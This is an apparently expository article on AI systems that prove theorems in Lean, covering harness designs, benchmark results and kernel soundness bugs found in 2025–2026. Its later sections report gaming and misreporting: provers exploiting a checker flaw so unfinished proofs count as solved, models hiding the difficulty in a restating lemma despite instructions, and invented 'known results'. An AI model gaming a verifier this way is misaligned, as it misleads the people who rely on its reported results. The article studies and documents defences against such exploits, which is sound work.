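For harder problems, the full system adds two models. One writes a proof in ordinary language. The other, the sketch model, turns that proof into a Lean outline of lemmas with `sorry` in place of their proofs. The prover then works on the lemmas in parallel.

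Lean's verdict isn't enough to train a sketch model. Lean can confirm that the theorem follows from the lemmas, but not that the lemmas are true or any easier than the theorem. An outline whose only lemma restates the theorem would pass. A sketch therefore earns 1 only if it meets all of these conditions, and −1 otherwise:

- Lean accepts the outline.
- It has at least three lemmas.
- The informal prover finds none of them false.
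- A language model acting as judge scores the plan at least 0.7 out of 1.

The judge is instructed to reject any outline that leaves the whole argument to one lemma with the same conclusion as the theorem, as DeepSeek's outline for the 1992 problem does. The judge can be wrong, like any model used as a grader, but its mistakes are less serious here because Lean still checks every lemma. They may train the sketch model to write poor plans, which waste computation, but they can't get a false proof accepted.

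A published example uses a Putnam problem from 1999, which asks for a proof that a polynomial that is never negative is a sum of squares of polynomials. The sketch model divided it into five lemmas:

1. The claim holds for the zero polynomial.
2. Any other such polynomial equals h²q, where h and q are polynomials and q is always positive.
3. A polynomial that is always positive is a sum of two squares.
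4. If q is a sum of two squares, so is h²q.
5. A sum of two squares has the form that the problem asks for.

The second and third contain most of the mathematics. The fourth just multiplies both squares by h², and the fifth is bookkeeping.

The prover tries both to prove and to disprove each lemma. If it disproves one, the sketch model revises the outline. If it can do neither, the system writes an informal proof of that lemma and splits it into smaller lemmas, up to four levels deep. If the whole search fails, the system restarts with the lemmas it has already proved.

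ByteDance tested the system on PutnamBench and on two sets of 100 algebra problems, FATE-H and FATE-X. FATE-H is roughly as hard as graduate coursework, and FATE-X is at least as hard as PhD qualifying exams. An H20-day in the table is one day of computing on an Nvidia H20 chip.

| System | Effort per problem | PutnamBench | FATE-H | FATE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-Prover 1.0, medium setting | 18 H20-days | 50.4% | 35% | 9% |
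| Seed-Prover 1.5, prover alone | 8 attempts, up to 8 rounds each | 54.4% | 57% | 10% |
| Seed-Prover 1.5, full system | 10 H20-days | 87.9% | 80% | 33% |

As of December 2025 (the next section covers later scores), the new prover on its own had solved 359 PutnamBench problems, 28 more than the old system, with much less computation. The full system had solved 580. Most of the improvement on PutnamBench therefore came with the informal proofs, the splitting into lemmas and the longer search, which took up to 53 hours on some problems. The number of solved problems rose by roughly the same amount each time the computation grew by a given factor, so each further gain required more computation than the last.

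The system solved 11 of the 12 new problems from the 2025 Putnam competition within nine hours, using up to 40 H20 GPU-days per problem.

### How much of this is self-improvement

Part of the progress fits the argument for self-improvement. During reinforcement learning, the Seed-Prover 1.5 model trained on its own attempts, checked only by Lean, and got better at problems outside the training set. Some provers also make training material from their failures. When a proof attempt fails, the Goedel system can use the Lean command `extract_goal` to save the unproved goals, then use those goals and their negations as new training statements.

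But all of these provers depended heavily on other models and on people, so they did not improve alone. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 learned its style of reasoning from DeepSeek-V3. The Goedel prover's first training proofs came from DeepSeek-Prover-V2, and its translator was first trained on 50,000 formal statements written by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The 8-billion-parameter Goedel prover still surpassed the DeepSeek prover it learned from, which is about 80 times its size. With 32 attempts, it scored 84.6% on MiniF2F, compared with 82.4% for the DeepSeek model.

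ByteDance built Seed-Prover 1.5 from the previous Seed-Prover. It first trained the model on synthetic examples of tool use, then improved it through reinforcement learning with Lean's verdicts as feedback. The training problems came from public datasets and formalized textbooks, and the informal proofs came from a version of Doubao-Seed-1.6, the company's general model.

The published training run also used a fixed set of problems, most of which were too easy by the end. ByteDance's researchers think that repeatedly using the trained model to collect more data might improve it further, but they left this for later work.

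## General-purpose models that consult Lean while they work

In 2026, general-purpose language models overtook provers trained specifically for Lean, largely because they could now consult Lean as they worked. In *LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved none of the 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition, even with 128 attempts at each, when it got no feedback between attempts. The same model solved all 12, for about $7 each, using a simple loop described in *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026). The model edits a proof, Lean checks it, and the model reads the errors and tries again.

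Researchers call the program that runs such a loop a harness. It gives the model its tools, returns Lean's messages and controls when the loop stops. The table compares general models in two harnesses with trained provers, including two from 2026, LongCat-Flash-Prover and Mistral's Leanstral 1.5.

| System | Kind of model | PutnamBench | FATE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 32 billion parameters | Lean prover | 12.8% | |
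| LongCat-Flash-Prover | Lean prover | 41.5% | |
| Leanstral 1.5 | Lean prover | 87.5% | 34% |
| Seed-Prover 1.5, full system | Lean prover | 87.9% | 33% |
| h1 with DeepSeek V4 Flash | general | 89.0% | 43% |
| h1 with GPT-5.5 | general | 99.7% | |
| h1 with GPT-5.6 Sol | general | | 90% |
| Eureka with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | general | 99.7% | |

The table shows that a model no longer needs to be a dedicated Lean prover to get the best scores. It doesn't measure how much specialized training helps, because the systems had different budgets and some of the provers are a year older than the general models.

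### One iteration of h1

Meta's researchers published h1 in October 2026. It starts with a Lean file that contains the theorem, with `sorry` in place of the proof. One iteration goes like this:

1. The model reasons about the problem and calls tools. It can edit the file, search Mathlib, look up a definition or test a fragment of a proof.
2. After every edit, Lean compiles the file and returns the errors and the goals that are still open.
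3. The model submits the file when it thinks the proof is finished. If it reaches a limit on the number of turns, often 50, the harness makes it submit.
4. A separate program, SafeVerify, confirms that the theorem is unchanged and that the proof contains no `sorry` and no extra axioms.
5. If SafeVerify rejects the file, a language model summarizes what the attempt proved, what failed and which lemmas looked useful. The next iteration starts from the same file with this summary in place of the old conversation.

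The loop repeats until SafeVerify accepts a proof or the money for that problem runs out.

Euclid's theorem makes a small example:

```lean
theorem larger_prime (n : ℕ) : ∃ p, n < p ∧ Nat.Prime p := by
  sorry
```

Suppose the model searches Mathlib for a theorem that there are infinitely many primes, finds `Nat.exists_infinite_primes`, and replaces `sorry` with `exact Nat.exists_infinite_primes n`. Lean reports a type mismatch because the theorem provides a prime that is at least n, but the goal requires one greater than n. The model compares the two types and changes the line to `exact Nat.exists_infinite_primes (n + 1)`. A prime that is at least n + 1 is greater than n, so Lean accepts it. Without search or feedback from Lean, the model would have had to recall exactly how Mathlib states the theorem.

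Hard problems take far longer. Among the searches that produced proofs SafeVerify accepted, the longest ran for 95 hours, and one went through 1,123 rounds of summarizing. The longest accepted proof had 7,124 lines.

With GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model from OpenAI, h1 solved 90 of the 100 FATE-X problems and 78 of 100 research conjectures from *Formal Conjectures* that mathematicians had already settled informally. It also solved 14 of 23 theorems at the level of PhD qualifying exams and all six problems of the 2026 IMO, at a cost of about $8 per IMO problem. h1 ran only once on each problem. The IMO result is the hardest to attribute to memorized solutions, because OpenAI released the model before the exam.

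### What the loop has to provide

Simple loops around the same model can produce very different results. AxProverBase, an earlier loop, has the model rewrite the whole proof after each round of feedback. With Google's Gemini 3 Flash and $20 per problem, it solved 18 of 100 PutnamBench problems, compared with 69 for h1. In 42% of the files that didn't compile, Lean stopped at a trivial error, an invalid import line. This error can't occur in h1 because its file already imports all of Mathlib.

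Moalla and colleagues also removed parts of h1 to measure their effect. Without the tools for searching Mathlib, inspecting definitions and testing fragments, the score fell from 69 to 49. Restoring any one of the search tools recovered most of the loss, so the model needed some way to look things up, but not a specific tool. The score also depended on how many turns h1 took between summaries. It solved 50 problems with one turn, 72 with ten and 60 with 200. Frequent summaries discard useful context, and very long conversations seem to make the model less effective.

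The harness also has to keep the model from giving up. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 63 FATE-X problems in Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, and 73 after the team added h1's instructions and Lean tools. It solved 83 in h1, which always starts another iteration after a rejected proof, whereas in Claude Code it could stop without calling the validator. On six research problems, one attempt with detailed instructions, including not to give up because a problem is open, did better than six attempts with one-line instructions.

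### Eureka and the price of a proof

Eureka, the public service described in the section on training signals, uses the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (anyone can download its parameters) without further training. In November 2026, Ganguly and colleagues reported that Eureka had proved 670 of the 672 PutnamBench problems at an average cost of $0.17, including failed attempts.

The team ran the model on a university supercomputer, so the price is what the tokens would have cost at DeepSeek's cheapest list rates. It depends heavily on caching, because each request repeats the whole conversation so far and DeepSeek charges very little for text it has recently processed. If that text cost ten times as much, the average would be $0.45. Reported costs for all but one of the other systems that solved at least 99% of PutnamBench range from $3.52 to $74 per problem. The exception is NEAR AI's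 system, which also uses DeepSeek models and has the same reported cost of $0.17.

A lead agent does most of the work and can test up to 32 candidate steps in Lean at once without changing its file. On difficult problems, it can start up to eight helpers. When a run ends without a proof, a new conversation begins from the saved file and notes. The first run proved 85.7% of PutnamBench, and restarts added another 14 percentage points.

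Because the team ran the model itself, it could record all of the model's reasoning, which providers of closed models hide or summarize. Eureka tends to plan first and experiment later. On mathematics problems, 24% of the turns in the first tenth of a run contained more than 4,000 tokens of reasoning, compared with less than 2% in the last tenth. A quarter of all turns contained only tool calls. So the model still does the mathematical planning, and Lean is most useful for working out the details.

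Models can use the same loop to prove that computer programs are correct. In the table, a specification is a formal statement of what a program should do, and a verification condition is one of the mathematical claims that together guarantee that the program meets its specification.

| Benchmark | What the system receives | Eureka | Best model trained for Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERINA | a program and its specification | 188 of 189 | 68.8% |
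| AlgoVeri | only the specification | 77 of 77 | 62.3% |
| NTP4VC | verification conditions | 585 of 600 | 3.0% |

On AlgoVeri, Eureka also had to write the programs, whereas the trained model received them from another model. Eureka disproved the remaining VERINA statement, which lacked a necessary assumption, and nine of the NTP4VC conditions. Revising its work using Lean's messages probably explains much of Eureka's lead, since every system in the comparison that does this, including *Aristotle* with its specially trained prover, proved at least 84.7% of VERINA. Eureka was weaker on graduate-level stochastic processes, where Mathlib lacks many of the definitions.

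PutnamBench has been public since 2024, so the model's training data may include some solutions. Eureka also proved five of the six problems from the 2026 IMO, which are much less likely to be in that data.

### Open problems

Google DeepMind tested this approach on unsolved problems with AlphaProof Nexus. In the full system, copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro edit Lean outlines, read Lean's errors and can send individual gaps to AlphaProof. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran it on 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators, and it solved nine. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), which Gemini had translated into Lean.

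One of the nine, Erdős problem 125, concerns the sums of two kinds of whole numbers, those that use only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 (0, 1, 3, 4, 9, 10 and so on) and those that use only 0 and 1 in base 4 (0, 1, 4, 5, 16, 17 and so on). The question, open since 1996, was whether the sums of one number of each kind make up at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers up to N, for all large enough N. The system proved that they don't. Its argument uses powers of 3 and 4 that nearly coincide, which leave gaps among the sums at larger and larger scales.

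Each solution cost a few hundred dollars to find, not counting the money spent on the other 344 problems. When Tsoukalas and colleagues examined a sample of the failures, they often found that the model had put the whole difficulty of the problem into one unproved lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words. The model did this even when told not to. Other outlines relied on lemmas that the model had invented but described as known results. Lean treats both kinds of lemma as unproved, so neither kind of outline could pass as a solution.

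With GPT-5.6 Sol, h1 settled eight of 236 problems that *Formal Conjectures* listed as open:

- two variants of Erdős problems
- three OEIS conjectures
- two conjectures about graphs from a collection called Written on the Wall II
- the existence of a particular highly entangled quantum state.

One of the Erdős variants concerns the van der Waerden number W(k), the smallest N for which every colouring of the numbers 1 to N in two colours contains k evenly spaced numbers of the same colour. For example, W(3) is 9. The proof shows that W(k) grows faster than 2ᵏ, with no upper bound on the ratio W(k)/2ᵏ. Short disproofs from h1 also showed that people had stated several conjectures incorrectly in Lean.

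Both projects failed on about 97% of the open Erdős problems or conjectures from *Formal Conjectures* that they tried. Nexus succeeded mainly in areas such as combinatorics and number theory, where Mathlib is well developed and a problem often splits into manageable parts.

### Simple loops against designed workflows

The full version of Nexus is far more elaborate than h1. It keeps a population of partial proofs, which a cheaper language model ranks seven at a time. The program turns these rankings into ratings like those of chess players and works more on the most promising proofs. Lean can't supply the ratings because it doesn't measure how close an unfinished proof is to success.

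Tsoukalas and colleagues then tried a basic version, in which separate copies of Gemini only edit, check and retry, on the nine solved Erdős problems, and it solved all nine. The full system was two to five times cheaper on two of the harder problems, including problem 125, but roughly twice as expensive on most of the others. Simple loops had done poorly on competition problems when the team planned the project, and the team credits better language models for much of the change. The basic version was tested only on problems that the full system had already solved, so its performance on the other 344 is unknown.

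Moalla and colleagues compared h1 with several systems in which people had prescribed the steps, such as planning, splitting a theorem into lemmas and assigning the lemmas to agents. Each row uses the same language model on both sides:

| Test and model | h1 | Designed workflow |
|---|---|---|
| PutnamBench, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 598 solved, $1.08 per problem | Goedel-Architect: 597 solved, $1.47 per problem |
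| PhD-level theorems, Claude Opus 4.6, four-hour limit | 8 of 23, $23 per solution | OpenGauss: 8 of 23, $25 per solution |
| PhD-level theorems, Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 of 23, $44 per solution | MerLean: 10 of 23, $118 per solution |
| Five Erdős problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.5% of attempts, $121 per success | Full Nexus: 76% of attempts, $317 per success |

The figure for h1 in the second row is the best of four runs, and Goedel-Architect had four attempts and the help of informal proofs. The last row leaves out Erdős problem 125 because h1 never solved it; all 16 attempts ended with Lean timing out. Across 707 benchmark problems, Moalla and colleagues found only two that a designed workflow solved and h1 didn't, and h1 solved one of those with a newer model.

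They present this as a case of the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's claim that general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods built on human expertise. The evidence is good for problems that fit in one file but less clear for larger projects, which h1 wasn't built to handle.

*LEAP* makes the opposite case. It also uses Gemini 3.1 Pro without special training, but organizes its work much more tightly:

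1. The model writes an informal proof, translates it into Lean and revises it using the error messages.
2. If that fails, it proposes lemmas and a Lean outline that proves the theorem from them.
3. Lean checks the outline, and a language model acting as reviewer judges whether the lemmas really make the problem easier.
4. The program adds the lemmas to a shared graph, and the same process starts on each one. Once any branch proves a lemma, every other branch can use it.

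In tests by Kung and colleagues, LEAP solved 42 of 60 olympiad-style problems that experts had stated in Lean. It solved 34 without the shared graph, when each branch had to prove its own lemmas. Numina, a less structured system built on a coding agent, solved 20 with the same model.

The reviewer also helped on A5, the hardest problem of the 2025 Putnam competition. LEAP solved it within two attempts with the reviewer but failed in all eight attempts without it. In one failed attempt, the model expanded the definitions in its goal to get a new lemma, then reversed the step and got a lemma identical to the original goal. Lean accepted the outline, and the model got stuck in a loop. Tsoukalas and colleagues saw a very similar failure in Nexus.

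However, h1 solved A5 with the same Gemini model and no reviewer. LEAP's tests show that LEAP does worse when structure is removed, but not that a well-equipped simple loop needs that structure. Testing h1 on the 60 olympiad problems could help settle this, but its published tests don't include them.

Structure has a clearer advantage when a proof is too big for one model to track. *LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) translated the results of two research papers into Lean by dividing the work among four kinds of agent. One plans the lemmas, one checks that the theorems match the paper, many prove individual lemmas, and one repairs the plan. The system completed all seven target theorems, with 258 lemmas and theorems in total. *Aristotle*, working as a single agent, failed on both papers after tens of hours. Claude's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem also relied on a shared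 plan. According to Anthropic, people gave only occasional high-level instructions, such as which major theorem to finish next.

### Feedback is not training

All these systems use Lean's messages to improve the proof, but the model itself doesn't change. h1 uses summaries to carry lessons from one iteration to the next, but only within a problem. A larger computing budget can help the system solve more problems, but the model's ability stays fixed, so this isn't the self-improvement promised in the argument.

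Consulting Lean would become self-improvement if the results went back into training, as with Seed-Prover 1.5. Ganguly and colleagues already offer other researchers records of their runs that could be used this way. For the solved problems, these include 1,896 accepted proofs or programs and the reasoning in more than 100,000 calls to the model. A company that runs a popular proving service could collect far more.

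Companies may already train their general models with feedback from Lean. DeepSeek used Lean's verdicts to train its earlier provers. Ganguly and colleagues say that Eureka had no task-specific training, but they are describing their own work, not DeepSeek's. Moalla and colleagues call most leading models black boxes and can't tell how much benchmark material the models saw in training. When OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, it gave the number of agents, messages and tokens but didn't say whether the model's training included proofs in Lean. Among the specialized provers, LongCat-Flash-Prover has its method, reinforcement learning with tools, in its full title.

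This gap matters because the scores fit two explanations. Lean's verdicts may have been an important part of the general models' training, in which case the models' success strongly supports the idea that a model can learn from a checker. Or skill in Lean may come mostly from general training in reasoning and programming, with Lean needed only to point out mistakes.

A test in *LEAP* gives the second explanation some support. Kung and colleagues compared 128 independent attempts with a single attempt that the model could revise up to 20 times using Lean's messages. On 30 of the olympiad problems, Gemini solved six with independent attempts and 11 with revision, while the trained Goedel prover went from three to two. Using error messages to revise a proof seems to be a general skill that the smaller prover lacked. But the numbers are small, and the Goedel team found that revision did help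 their model on easier benchmarks. A proper test would train two copies of one general model, only one with Lean's verdicts, and compare them in the same harness.

### Lean's part in the famous results of 2026

In Nexus and h1, Lean's messages shaped the search, so Lean helped find the proofs as well as check them. Lean played a different role in the most famous results, as far as the developers describe it.

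According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the agents found their proof about 88 hours after the first one started. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it. The agents could run code while searching for the proof, but OpenAI doesn't say whether any of them used Lean. Its staff steered the work by passing the most useful ideas from each group of agents to the others, which doesn't require a proof checker.

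Anthropic describes a similar order of events for an August result on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. Claude found the result first, then began work on a Lean version with a staff member while two of the company's mathematicians examined the argument.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found with Claude, came out on November 20. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, reports that it appeared as about 17 million lines of Lean with a short explanatory note, rather than a conventional paper. Lean is therefore the main reason for anyone else to believe the proof. The Lean code doesn't show how Claude found the proof, and Liu doesn't say whether Lean guided the search.

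These results are therefore weak evidence that feedback from a checker drives mathematical discovery. They do show that models can find very hard proofs by reasoning in ordinary language and formalizing the proofs only at the end.

Writing the formal version can still add some mathematics. In *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification*, Ju, Gao and colleagues (2026) used one agent to solve a 2014 algebra problem in ordinary language and a second to translate the solution into Lean. The second agent had to fill gaps in both the argument and the papers it cited. Someone else can also write the formal proof. Alpöge used Claude to construct a complex structure on the six-sphere, a six-dimensional analogue of the ordinary sphere's surface, and Boris Alexeev of OpenAI proved a version of the statement in Lean. Quanta Magazine reported that mathematicians were only beginning to work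 out how the two proofs are connected.

Certification is also changing when mathematicians announce their work. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote on the blog Computational Complexity (2026) that Lean now serves as a time-stamp, which lets people claim a theorem before writing an explanation others can follow. Tristan Buckmaster, who worked with Alpöge on the equations of fluid flow, held back one result in September because Lean had not yet verified it.

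## When the checker accepts a false proof

Anyone who uses Lean's verdicts, whether to train a model or to certify a theorem, assumes that an accepted proof is valid. In 2025 and 2026, Lean accepted several that were not. The fault behind a false acceptance can lie in any of three layers:

- The kernel decides whether a proof term proves the formal statement. A flaw that lets it accept a proof of something false is a soundness bug.
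- The surrounding Lean software reads the file, runs the tactics, stores the results and displays warnings.
- The reward script, which AI developers usually write themselves, reads Lean's output and turns it into a score.

The logic behind the kernel is more trustworthy than the code. Hales cites a 1997 paper by B. Werner that translates set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, into a logic like Lean's, and translates that logic back into set theory with extra axioms about very large infinite sets. A contradiction in the logic would therefore also be a contradiction in this slightly extended set theory, and few mathematicians expect one there. The false proofs of 2025 and 2026 exploited programming mistakes rather than a flaw in the logic.

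### Unfinished proofs that counted as finished

One of Lean's tactics searches the library for theorems that might apply to the current goal. When the tactic leaves a gap in the proof, Lean fills it with a hidden `sorry` and normally warns the user. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) explains that in versions before 4.20.0, an unusual combination of conditions could suppress the warning. At least three proofs that DeepSeek reported as successes of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this flaw, one on MiniF2F and two on PutnamBench.

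The fault was outside the kernel. Lean treats an unfinished proof as depending on an extra axiom, a claim it accepts without proof, and a single command lists every axiom a theorem depends on. But the usual script only checks that the file compiles and does not contain `sorry`, and these proofs passed both checks.

In August 2026, Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, reported how often this happens. They ran three provers on four benchmarks, using a version of Lean that still had the flaw, and listed the axioms behind every proof that compiled. They found no unfinished proofs among the successes of the Goedel and Kimina provers. The 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek prover had some, all on PutnamBench:

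| Method | Attempts per problem | Apparently solved | Removed by the audit | Really solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 32 | 13 | 4 | 9 |
| Plain sampling | 128 | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 11 | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 19 | 25 |

With plain sampling, four times as many attempts appeared to solve five more problems, but only one of the five was a real gain. Tree search produced more false proofs than plain sampling, but Vamshi and Yang don't attribute this to the search method. The audit results support their view. With 128 attempts, the audit removed 44% of the successes from plain sampling and 43% of those from tree search, which also found more valid proofs. Each figure comes from a single run.

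The same model hardly ever tried the trick on a set of 200 physics problems, and the trick never worked there. Vamshi and Yang suggest that the model had too little knowledge of physics to write the Lean code that has to surround the trick. If they are right, a prover may get better at exploiting a flaw as it gets better at mathematics.

### Why training finds rare flaws

A person trying to prove a theorem has no reason to write the strange input that triggers most of these flaws, and would probably be suspicious if a hard proof suddenly went through. But a model in training makes millions of attempts, and the training program reinforces whatever earned a reward.

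Suppose a flaw in the checker lets through one false proof per million attempts. Dong and Ma's self-play system made 241 million attempts, so about 240 false proofs would have passed. That is few compared with the number of valid proofs of easy statements, but valid proofs of hard statements are much rarer. In their Isabelle experiment, only 131 of 2.5 million attempts at the unproved statements were correct. At the same error rate, two or three false proofs would also have passed, making up about 2% of the proofs available for retraining. Retraining on them would lead the model to write such proofs more often, raising the rate above one in a million.

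GRPO would amplify the problem in the same way. The only accepted proof in a group of eight gets an advantage of +2.65 whether or not it is valid, so GRPO would reinforce invalid proofs most strongly on problems the model rarely solves validly. False statements make this worse, because an attempt at one can earn a reward only by exploiting a flaw in the checking. Large machine-translated collections contain many such statements.

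Ammanamanchi and colleagues conclude that provers trained by reinforcement learning "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward". The DeepSeek case fits this prediction but doesn't establish it. The audit tested a finished model, so it can't show whether the model learned the trick from its rewards. Two other provers that had also trained on Lean's verdicts never succeeded with it.

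### The "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture

Lean's kernel had an excellent record for years. *Lean4Lean* (2024), which describes a checker for Lean written in Lean, notes that nobody reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel during that version's release history. Joachim Breitner, who works at the Lean FRO, the organization that develops Lean, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that the situation changed in 2026 because AI models became very good at finding bugs.

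In July, Patrick Hulin found a kernel bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The bug caused little alarm because exploiting it required a hostile program running in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already had more direct ways to get a false proof accepted (The Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.1*, 2026).

A more serious case followed within days. The Collatz conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean proof that the conjecture is false. The proof contained no `sorry`, and it was accepted by both Lean and nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

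*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the proof exploited a gap in the kernel. In an unusual kind of data type definition, one component was missing from the version the kernel examined, so the kernel never checked it. This was enough to prove `False`, from which any statement follows, so the same method could have "proved" the conjecture just as easily. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short proof of `False` and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix an hour later.

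nanoda did check the missing component, but Kumar's copy was a week old and had an unrelated bug. The false proof was constructed to get past both. By the time Gopinathan reported the Lean bug, nanoda's had been fixed for a week, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof. Kumar believes that the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. Breitner's hypothesis is that models strong enough to find the Lean bug had only just become available.

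### The flaws that OpenAI's models found

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used an AI model specialized in cybersecurity to look for other mistakes in the kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), published on August 10, lists fixes for six confirmed or possible soundness bugs, including Hulin's and the one behind the Collatz proof. Two of the six could also make Comparator, the tool for checking untrusted proofs, accept a false proof if it used only Lean's official kernel.

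Selsam reported three more flaws, which OpenAI's internal models had found. The developers released fixes on August 21 and included them in Lean 4.34.0 in September. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) and The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) describe how other checkers handled them:

| Flaw in the official kernel | Other checkers |
|---|---|
| Whether two expressions counted as equal could depend on which comparisons the kernel had made earlier | nanoda rejected both false proofs that an OpenAI agent built from it |
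| A test for whether something is a proposition answered "no" to malformed input instead of rejecting it | nanoda accepted the false proof too; the developers believe that lean4lean would not have |
| A counter in Lean's memory management could overflow and corrupt data | Checkers that don't use Lean's runtime software were unaffected |

The overflow could lead to a false proof only on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, which many computers have.

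The kernel also relies on GMP, a library that Lean's developers didn't write, for arithmetic with very large numbers. Versions of GMP before 6.3.0 contain bugs that can make Lean produce incorrect results in rare cases. Some official Lean releases used an older version, but Lean now requires 6.3.0 or newer.

### What each defence catches

Lean's manual distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which mislead the user or exploit bugs. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category. This is a statement about how carefully to check them, whatever the model was trying to do. The manual describes a series of increasingly strict checks:

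| Check | What it catches | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Compile the file | Missing steps, honest mistakes in tactics | Unfinished proofs of cited theorems, extra axioms |
| List the axioms | Unfinished proofs anywhere in the chain, extra axioms | Theorems that a program added without a kernel check |
| Recheck the stored proof with lean4checker | Theorems that a program added without a kernel check | Deliberately corrupted files, tricks that change what the statement means |
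| Use Comparator with the official kernel | Altered statements, hostile code that runs during compilation | Some bugs in the official kernel |
| Use Comparator with several kernels | Kernel bugs that at least one of the others doesn't share | Flaws that affect every kernel in use, errors in the trusted statement |

In *A better Lean checker*, Rute (2025) showed why the weaker checks aren't enough and called for a stricter official tool after the DeepSeek case. A Lean file can redefine the plus sign to mean multiplication and then prove that 1 + 0 = 0. The proof compiles, relies on no suspicious axioms and passes lean4checker. The kernel correctly accepts it, because 1 × 0 is 0. Comparator prevents this because the user writes the statement separately, where the plus sign keeps its usual meaning.

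Axiom lists also help against errors involving compiled code. Lean lets a proof settle a claim by running compiled code, and the kernel accepts the result without checking it. If the code and the formal definition disagree, the proof can be wrong. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, shows a tiny bogus proof with Lean's blue check marks beside it. The flaw was in a function that cuts pieces out of text, not in the kernel. The notes for Lean 4.34.0 describe a mismatch between that function's definition and its behaviour when run. Proofs that rely on compiled code carry an extra axiom, so Ammanamanchi and colleagues advise benchmark developers to forbid or carefully restrict such proofs.

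They also list the DeepSeek flaw among the problems that Comparator doesn't address. This seems too pessimistic, at least for the proofs that Vamshi and Yang removed. All of those depended on the axiom for unfinished proofs, which is not on Comparator's list of permitted axioms.

A reward script can therefore block the more common ways of getting a false proof accepted, even if the kernel is imperfect. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend using a patched version of Lean, checking the axioms, specifying which tactics are allowed, and applying the strictest available verification to the reward itself. A training program that looks for disproofs as well as proofs can also raise an alarm whenever Lean accepts both a statement and its full negation, which a sound checker would never do.

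### How much several kernels help

Much of the evidence from 2026 is reassuring. The kernel flaws that Selsam reported all needed deliberately constructed input, so a person writing ordinary Lean code was very unlikely to trigger them. According to de Moura, the Collatz bug and the first batch of OpenAI's discoveries were reachable only through metaprogramming, in which a program builds Lean code and can send it directly to the kernel. When someone suggested restricting metaprogramming during the discussion of the Collatz proof, de Moura rejected the idea because an attacker can also tamper with Lean's files or memory, so the kernel has to reject bad input by itself.

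Breitner wrote in December that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug without being asked to, only publicity stunts that made it look that way. The DeepSeek prover shows that a model can exploit a flaw without being asked. This doesn't contradict Breitner, because the prover isn't an agent that looks for bugs and its trick worked outside the kernel.

The strongest part of the defence is that Lean stores complete proof terms, which separate programs can check again. Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, doubts that this is worth the trouble. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he compares stored proofs to a spare car that a driver tows everywhere in case of a breakdown. In the case of the Collatz proof, the separate check failed too. Paulson prefers a design in which only a small set of inference rules can create a theorem, so that the system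 needs no stored proofs and its kernel can stay simpler. He acknowledges that Isabelle has also had soundness bugs.

Paulson also wrote, on July 30, that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that the main kernel had missed. Two days later de Moura reported several such cases. The independent checker nanoda had caught every mistake in the first batch that OpenAI's model found. These were test cases from people hunting for bugs, so they show that a second kernel can catch what the first one misses, but not how often it would save a real project from an error.

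However, kernels are less independent than they look. lean4lean shared the Collatz bug because its code for handling data types was translated from the official kernel. nanoda shared the flaw in the proposition test, even though Bailey wrote nanoda separately. Multiplying two kernels' failure rates would therefore underestimate the risk that both accept a false proof, especially when an attacker can test a proof against both.

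Lean's developers responded by proving a kernel correct. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) describes this kernel, con-leche, which Claude wrote and verified in Lean under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. If set theory is consistent, con-leche can't accept a proof of `False` unless the software that compiles and runs it has a bug. To reduce that risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into con-ron, a version in Rust, which has a different compiler. Breitner also used a verification tool to prove that con-ron follows the same algorithm.

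The official kernel checked con-leche's correctness proof, so there is some circularity. This could cause a false acceptance only if the official kernel wrongly accepted that proof and con-leche has a bug that the proof hid.

Since version 4.35.0, Lean has included four additional kernels, and one command can check a project with all of them. The verified kernel con-leche uses about 31% fewer processor instructions than the official kernel on Mathlib and checks the whole library in about 100 seconds with eight threads. When the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, mathematicians and Lean developers used con-leche to check it.

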